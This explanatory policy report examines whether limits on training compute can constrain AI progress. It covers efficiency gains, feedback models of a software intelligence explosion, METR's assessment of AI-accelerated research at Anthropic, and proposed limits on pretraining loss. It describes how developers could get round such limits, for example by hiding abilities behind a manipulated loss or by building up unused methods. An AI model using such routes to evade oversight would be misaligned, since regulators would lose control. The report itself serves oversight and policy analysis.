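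The five-day run would be above the EU's threshold but below California's, and the one-day run would be below both. But the laboratory would probably not stop at matching its old model. After a year of better methods, another 29-day run would be as effective as 6 × 10^26 FLOP with the old ones. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods raise capability by about 0.3 units a year on their scale when training compute stays fixed. While training runs were also growing, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

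On those figures, a little over half of the usual progress would continue if training compute were frozen. But laboratories achieved the sixfold rate while adding staff and chips every year, so that rate might fall on a cluster that has stopped growing. It might also rise if AI takes over the research.

### Published rates and why they differ

Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. To separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs, they used the formula C = k log F + b, where C is capability, F is training FLOP, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier.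 Under this formula, a year of better methods raised capability as much as multiplying training compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

Three model families are a small sample. The estimated yearly gain is fivefold for the first Llama models, fourfold for Llama 2 and twentyfold for Llama 3.1. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

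Other estimates are just as scattered. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists two central estimates of threefold a year, one from 2024 and one from 2025, and another from 2025 of sixteen- to twentyfold. The post's own best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Applied to the example cluster, that range gives very different results:

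| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP to match the 10^26 model after one year | Time on the cluster after one year | Time on the cluster after two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10^25 | 14 days | 7 days | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10 days | 3 days | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5 days | 19 hours | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 3 days | 7 hours | 12 months |
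| 50-fold | 2 × 10^24 | 14 hours | 17 minutes | 7 months |

The last column also shows that a tenfold cut in a compute threshold would gain anywhere from seven months to more than three years.

Much of the disagreement comes from poor data. An estimate needs each model's training compute, capability and release date, and outsiders usually have to guess the compute. If they have overestimated it for other recent models, as they did for Claude, efficiency has improved faster than studies based on such guesses suggest.

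One approach is to pick a level of capability and track how the compute needed to reach it falls, but few models sit at any given level. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair gives a gain of more than 200 million-fold in a year. The alternative is a statistical model of compute, capability and time, which often assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods on any given date. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, argued that this assumption could make one of the threefold estimates far too high.

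Most estimates mainly capture pretraining, because developers publish little about the compute they use afterwards. Distillation complicates them further. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the training compute, but that figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher. A laboratory on a fixed cluster has already trained the teacher, so it can use distillation to run its existing abilities with less compute. Epoch AI points out, however, that distilling from the best existing model does not by itself produce a more capable one.

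### Gains that depend on scale

A rate that researchers measured while training runs were growing may not apply to runs of a fixed size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to particular inventions. They removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. The inventions they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding published figures for those they had not tested still left the total below a hundredfold.

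They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one that took more compute. Extending these trends to the larger training runs of 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more in larger runs.

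Part of the measured sixfold rate may come from old inventions that help more as runs get larger. On the example cluster, that part would stop once runs stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of growing mixture-of-experts transformers, which activate only some of their parts for each piece of text. The series becomes about 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but shows no yearly gain relative to ordinary transformers because its advantage over them is always twofold. The cluster table may also be too optimistic in its lower rows, since a method that works well at 10^26 FLOP may lose some of its advantage in a run a hundred times smaller.

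Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Their evidence is suggestive, but they extrapolated over several orders of magnitude from very small models, the largest with 29 million parameters. They did not test changes to training data, and the study stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

Epoch AI argues that better data, including text written by other models, probably accounts for a large share of recent gains. Part of its evidence is that capabilities kept improving during a year when training compute grew little. Old inventions that help only in larger runs can't easily explain that improvement, or the new Claude models that advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 FLOP.

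Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, class advances as compute-dependent if they bring most of their benefit in large training runs, and compute-independent if they help at any size. They measure each advance by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs for a given result divided by the compute the new method needs. In the original transformer paper, for example, the best earlier English-to-French translation model took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, and the basic transformer matched it with 3.3 × 10^18, a gain of about 23-fold. Their full estimate is 20- to 50-fold for the transformer and about sevenfold for mixture of experts, both of which they class as compute-dependent.

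The compute-independent advances include a better way of encoding word order and FlashAttention, which speeds up one of the transformer's main calculations. Sanderson and colleagues tested several advances of each kind on small language models of two sizes. Together, the compute-independent advances produced a gain of up to 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones. The researchers conclude that hardware restrictions may slow progress but cannot stop it entirely.

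Dependence on scale is a bigger obstacle for a university or a company under export controls than for a leading laboratory. A cluster that can perform 10^26 FLOP in a month is large enough to use most known compute-dependent advances. Its owner would miss out on advances that begin to help only at, say, 10^28 FLOP, and might not recognise them, because they would look useless in every experiment it could run.

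### The compute it takes to find an invention

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) measured how much compute researchers used to develop new methods. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and consulted the paper that introduced each one. Where the paper gave enough detail, he added up the FLOP used in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

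The amounts of computation were often tiny by current standards. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which the example cluster performs in one second. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Some of those nine still needed many chips for testing.

Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under a compute cap. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have allowed about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

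However, the requirements are rising. Excluding innovations that needed almost no computation, the FLOP used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware required grew about twofold. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. The example cluster could still run about a hundred sets of experiments of that size a month.

That figure is too generous, because Barnett could count only published experiments on ideas that worked. The count omits failed attempts, most later tests at full scale, and all unpublished work at closed laboratories. If each success in 2028 came with a hundred failures that each used as much compute, the cluster would produce about one success a month. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining.

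Barnett's finding is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' warning. The transformer took little compute to discover, but its advantage grew with the size of the training run. A laboratory on a fixed cluster can therefore keep finding ideas that take little compute to discover, but it gains from each only what the idea yields at the cluster's scale.

### The feedback model

None of these rates allows for AI doing the research. Most attempts to include it start from an equation for technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how researchers have adapted it to AI. In terms of growth rates, it reads:

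growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of software, usually measured as algorithmic efficiency.
- L is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- δ (delta) is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they gain less because some of them repeat each other's work.
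- β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. The higher it is, the more each improvement slows down the next.

With a fixed number of human researchers, L is constant, so growth slows as A rises. If AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, L is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is 0.8, each doubling of A makes growth about 23% faster when β is 0.5 and about 13% slower when β is 1.

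Growth therefore accelerates when r, defined as λ/β, is greater than 1. An r of 2 means that software efficiency doubles twice each time cumulative research effort doubles. (Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 under the same condition.) A software-driven fast takeoff needs r to stay above 1 for some time.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r in two ways. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, they compared each field's rate of software progress with its research effort, measured by the number of published papers. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, while the ranges for the other two fields include values below 1.

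For the other estimate, Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's own growth from late 2022. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold. With these converted to continuous growth rates and compute given two-thirds of the weight, total research input grew at a rate of about 1.15. Software progress of threefold a year is a rate of 1.1, so r is just below 1. If the true figure is sixfold, r is about 1.6, and if tenfold, about 2. Whether r is above or below 1 therefore depends on the disputed rate of efficiency gains.

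Even an r of 2 might not be enough. Much of OpenAI's growing research input was compute, which would be constant on a fixed cluster. Ho and Whitfill show that under a common assumption about how labour and compute combine, only labour's share of r, about a third, still counts. This correction brings all of their central estimates below 1 and would bring an r of 2 down to about 0.7.

Chan and colleagues calculated how fast progress would accelerate without that correction. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates across the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assumed that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, which is hard to reconcile with researchers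 duplicating each other's work. With λ set to 1 and r unchanged, the same calculation gives about 23 months.

Chan and colleagues also give several reasons why estimates of r could be wrong. Research effort and compute grew together in the past, so some of the gains attributed to research may have come from larger runs. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, so the true r could be higher.

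### Better researchers or more of them

The equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers this implausible. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead divides AI research into tasks and tracks two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work each chip does on those tasks.

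A takeoff on fixed chips needs gains in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, a huge AI workforce ends up waiting for humans to finish the tasks it can't do. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks but has no more chips to do them with, so each task gets less compute.

Tadepalli calculates separate returns for progress in capability and in efficiency, and both have to exceed 1 for a takeoff. The capability estimate uses METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and its central value is 3.45. The central value for efficiency is only 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, a takeoff occurred in 49% of runs, which leaves the question open. The yearly rate of efficiency gains contributes more to the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. A takeoff occurred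 in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so 49% is probably too high if experiments are a serious constraint.

Time is another constraint. Ord shows that growth can approach infinity within a finite time, as some versions of the equation predict, only if the time taken by each round of the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. A laboratory that needs three months to train each new model can complete only two rounds in half a year, however capable its AI researchers are. It can shorten the loop by updating an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows by how much.

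Software must also reach a limit eventually. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten once AI has automated AI research, which would be 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. The researchers did not measure this range, but even its low end would be a millionfold efficiency gain on fixed hardware.

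### Whether experiments hold everything back

Sceptics' main objection is that AI research is experimental. Researchers can't tell whether an idea works until they test it, and testing takes chips. Millions of AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Economists describe this kind of constraint with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. The elasticity, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. With equal weights on research labour L and experiment compute K, research output Y is:

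Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose labour and compute both start at 1, so output is also 1, and labour then grows while compute stays fixed. If the elasticity σ is below 1, output approaches a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1−σ)). The ceiling is 2 when σ is 0.5 and 32 when σ is about 0.83.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
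| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

The rows differ by less than a factor of two with ten times the labour, but range from 2 to 1,000 with a million times the labour. Evidence from laboratories that use AI to multiply their research labour tenfold would therefore be of little help in predicting the effect of a millionfold increase.

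Sceptics have cited an elasticity of 0.7, which is an estimate for American manufacturing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If a company responds to such a change by using far more compute per researcher, the two inputs are easy to substitute.

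On this test the elasticity was 2.58, which would mean no ceiling. But companies may have bought more compute because their models were growing and useful experiments had to grow with them. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis with a different input, the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The elasticity was then −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more of these large experiments.

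The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much on it as on training. They based this on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's compute that year went to research rather than final training runs. The assumption also forces the number of near-frontier experiments to be constant, which Whitfill and Wu acknowledge could badly distort the second result.

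Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several replies to the sceptics. Estimates from manufacturing are based on small changes in the ratio of workers to machines, and on adding workers rather than making them smarter. Better researchers can choose better experiments, stop bad ones early and learn more from small tests. Efficiency gains also reduce the compute each experiment needs at a given level of capability, so a fixed cluster can run more of them.

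A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the largest training run. Forethought responds that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though researchers can now run fewer such experiments than ten years ago because the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips. Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken this reply. If much of the measured progress came from using old inventions in ever larger runs, it could have continued even while a shortage of large experiments slowed the search for new ones.

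The central question is therefore how well small experiments predict large runs. Developers already use scaling laws to extrapolate from small runs. But Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Ho and Whitfill propose testing this directly by randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing what they discover.

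The two sides' estimates are closer than their arguments suggest. Forethought considers an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1 most likely, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10% to 40%. Epoch AI's post predicts strong bottlenecks but still puts the chance of a similar amount of software progress in a year at about 15%.

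### What six months could yield

These pieces give a rough estimate for the laboratory that buys no chips for six months. Suppose unlimited AI labour immediately raises research output to the ceiling for a given elasticity, and output stays there. If λ is 1, efficiency grows over t years by a factor of (1 + β × m × g × t)^(1/β), where m is research output as a multiple of today's and g is the natural logarithm of today's yearly gain. The table uses a β of 0.7, which corresponds to an r of about 1.4.

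| Research output | If efficiency now grows 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 times (elasticity 0.5) | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 5 times (elasticity 0.7) | 4.6 | 7.6 | 10 |
| 32 times (elasticity 0.83) | 40 | 78 | 110 |

At sixfold a year, efficiency normally grows about 2.4-fold in six months. The first row is lower because research input no longer grows while ideas still get harder to find. Doubling research output produces about eight months of normal progress in six months, and multiplying it by 32 produces about two and a half years of normal progress in the same time.

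On Ho and colleagues' scale, a 3.2-fold gain would be worth about a third of the capability gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, a 7.6-fold gain about 60% of it, and a 78-fold gain about 1.3 times the gap. If experiments tightly constrain progress, a limit on chips would still hold back most of the progress that a takeoff might bring. If they constrain it only loosely, the laboratory could improve by more than a full model generation before it next buys chips.

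The estimate covers only training efficiency and leaves out better tools and longer reasoning. It also doesn't account for training time, so the laboratory would have to get much of the larger gains by continuing to train models it already has.

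## Measuring where recent capability gains came from

Some of the acceleration these models try to predict has already begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and METR thinks AI caused most of the speed-up. The finding matters for compute rules only to the extent that the extra progress came from software, because a limit on chips would still slow a laboratory that sped up by using more chips.

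### Comparing trends inside a laboratory

An assessor with access to a company's records can try to separate software from hardware by tracking four things for every model the company trains:

- training compute, with separate figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning
- pretraining loss on a fixed set of text that the company keeps out of training
- capability scores, including those of unreleased models
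- AI's share of the research work behind the model

A jump in capability scores doesn't by itself show whether the gain came from a huge training run, a better training method or more practice on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. Comparing the trends narrows the possibilities.

| What the trends show | Likely source of the gain |
|---|---|
| Training compute grows faster, loss falls faster and scores rise faster | Bigger training runs |
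| Training compute stays on its old trend but loss falls faster | Better pretraining methods or data |
| Loss hardly moves but scores rise | Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or better tools |
| AI's share of research rises, then loss or scores improve faster | Possibly AI researchers, working through any of the routes above |

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Mowshowitz (2026) infers in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reinforcement learning and the shift to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply a larger model.

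Then pretraining started to improve quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Reinforcement learning can't explain this, because it happens after pretraining loss is measured. But bigger runs and better methods both lower loss, so an assessor would need to know each model's training compute to separate their effects. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small.

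Deciding whether a trend has changed takes some statistical judgement. Epoch AI fits several shapes to the same capability data, including a straight line, a line with one break, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and curves that keep steepening. The shape matters because a single break could come from one new method, while a feedback loop should produce a curve that keeps steepening. The speed-up that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 coincided with the introduction of reasoning models, which were trained with a new method, so a faster trend is not by itself evidence that AI is doing the research.

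### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the assessment, which ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

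The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. METR estimates that scores have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The baseline period starts around the time of the 2024 speed-up that Epoch AI found, so the new acceleration is in addition to the gains from early reasoning models.

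Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that including recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic publication, to about 1.9. Mowshowitz says these models also make it hard to maintain that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate, which someone who saw only the public models could argue.

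The result also depends on how METR analyses the scores, with reasonable choices giving anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the growth that followed, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR's overall uncertainty is therefore wider than the confidence interval, and it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were nearer 1.3 or 3.

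METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, although other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, so without AI's help Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate instead of 1.9 times. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic researchers described "signs of life" that it might soon.

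Ho and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how much more software improvements must now contribute. On their scale, the best models gained 0.55 a year, about 0.3 from better methods and 0.25 from growth in training compute. A 1.9-fold acceleration would raise the total to about 1.05. If training compute kept growing at its old rate and still contributed 0.25, better methods would have to contribute 0.8, about 2.7 times as much as before. If the acceleration were 1.4-fold, the lower estimate, they would have to contribute 0.52, or 1.7 times as much. This split is an average across developers and uses a different scale from the AECI, so Anthropic's figures could differ a good deal.

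### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the redactions and their subjects, which were key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

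Anyone estimating progress on a fixed cluster would need much the same information, above all the yearly rate of efficiency gains and the strength of the bottlenecks. METR saw evidence on both, but outsiders have to trust its judgement. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

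A regulator with the legal power to demand documents would not be in that position. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should see the full report.

Access would not solve every problem. The AECI covers well-specified tasks with clear answers, and METR is uncertain how closely scores on them track broader ability. Anthropic's models also score so high on many of the benchmarks that little further improvement can show up. A company's progress could therefore speed up on the index without speeding up much on other work, or the reverse.

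### Measuring how much research AI does

OpenAI has published more detail about its researchers' daily work, but no comparable estimate of overall acceleration. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

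Before June 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each human workday. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the 90th-percentile researcher more than $7,000.

Runtime measures how much AI a company uses rather than how much research it gets done, because an agent may achieve much less or much more in an hour than a person would. Two of OpenAI's other measures are more informative. The first, how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths, generally rose between January and July. But among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of the successes needed at least one human intervention. The second measure is the kind of work that researchers delegate, which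 OpenAI sorted into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Agent use grew in every phase, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total.

Productivity gains are hard to infer from code output. Anthropic found that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure still implies that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's effective output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though others at METR disagree.

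Counting padding as useful code overstates the gain in research output. If output is the square root of code multiplied by everything else a researcher contributes, and only code increases, then eight times the code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If half of the new code is padding, useful code rises only fourfold and output doubles.

Surveying staff has not worked well so far. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of employees' use of AI provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Earlier METR research had also found that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated.

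Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a stricter definition, under which AI accelerates labour fourfold if the company would be equally happy giving up AI in exchange for technical staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, at four times their normal speed. According to the post, it is very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level. Even a fourfold acceleration of labour would not make progress four times as fast, because experiments still need chips.

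### Neither company's chips stood still

OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Their use of coding agents had grown over the same period, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly, so some of the extra experiments may be due to the added compute. To check, an assessor would need to know the compute per researcher and the size of each experiment. If a company ran three times as many experiments of the same size on three times the compute, it ran no more experiments per unit of compute than before.

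METR ruled out only *faster* growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration at Anthropic. Training compute growing at its old rate could still produce part of each year's progress. Research also needs compute for experiments and for running AI agents, and Anthropic was adding chips throughout this period. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year and points out that revenue pays for more compute.

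Neither case shows how fast a laboratory can improve on fixed hardware. In the rough calculation from Ho and colleagues' formula, better methods account for about three-quarters of Anthropic's faster progress (0.8 out of 1.05). This doesn't mean that three-quarters would continue if the company stopped adding chips, because some of those methods came from experiments on newly acquired chips.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but METR was looking at a company whose supply of chips was growing. OpenAI describes compute as a constraint that "may become more important over time as other bottlenecks diminish". One would expect this if AI multiplies research labour faster than a company can add chips. The constraint would tighten sooner on a fixed cluster.

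### A common limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI published its loss data to support a proposal by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that developers should use a measure of this skill to set shared safety standards.

The measure is log-perplexity, which is the same thing as pretraining loss. For a text of N tokens, it is:

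log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log p for each token

Here p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.90 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between about 2.5 equally likely tokens, and 0.69 corresponds to about two.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specific milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. A fall of 0.1 in loss would take about four and a half years at the rate Cotra and colleagues found for the years before 2026, and less than eight months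 at the 2026 rate.

A loss limit would capture some gains on installed hardware that a training-compute threshold misses. If a laboratory finds a better pretraining method and repeats a run with the same number of FLOP, its loss will be lower. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone because gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the acceleration.

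Comparing companies is difficult, partly because developers split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. If two models each have a total loss of 1.8 on a word, the one that splits it into two tokens has a loss of 0.9 per token, while the one that splits it into three has a loss of 0.6. The second model would look far closer to the limit without being any better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, and using a shared test set would remove others.

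Companies can also manipulate loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that occurs in the text. An auditor would spot this trick at once. To catch subtler versions, auditors would have to read the training code and datasets, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

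Larsen and colleagues worry more about overhang, meaning progress a company has made but not yet used. Under a loss limit, researchers could keep discovering better training methods without applying them to a large run. If the limit were later relaxed, or one company broke it, capability could rise very quickly on the chips already installed. Thieves could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit because it would give people more time, but they would prefer to restrict algorithmic progress as well.

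### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and setting out three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift the measured loss by changing how they train the model or format the test. A limit might also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaces.

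Kaplan's figures show how much a loss limit could miss. The AECI rose from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 140 for 3.7 Sonnet while loss hardly changed. The figures for OpenAI's models, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives them, show a larger gap. Suppose developers had agreed not to train any model with a loss below 0.90:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Allowed under a limit of 0.90? |
|---|---|---|---|
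| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | Yes |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | No |

The limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. It would also have treated GPT-4o and o3 as almost identical, although their scores were 22 points apart. Differences in test settings make small gaps unreliable, but they are unlikely to explain a 22-point gap.

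Any limit that ignores reinforcement learning has this weakness, whether it is a loss limit or a compute threshold that counts only pretraining. The EU and California avoid part of it by counting the FLOP used in later training, including reinforcement learning. But FLOP don't measure the capability that training adds, so a more efficient reinforcement learning method could still produce a large gain while adding little to the total.

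Reinforcement learning might also be enough to produce the kind of system that a limit is meant to delay. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could probably then help build even more capable ones without crossing the loss limit.

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 supports Kaplan's concern that restricting one activity moves effort to another. After early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI required researchers to run it only in more secure environments. Over the following week, in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the GPU allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline, so total use in that part of the company hardly changed. Astra's restrictions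 were unrelated to loss, but the episode shows how quickly a laboratory can move its existing chips to other work.

Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than it may seem. Pachocki proposed combining loss with other measurements and listed as one problem with the proposal that loss doesn't capture progress outside pretraining. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. An assessor could therefore use loss as an early signal, before reinforcement learning begins, and rely on other measures to decide whether the finished model has crossed a limit.

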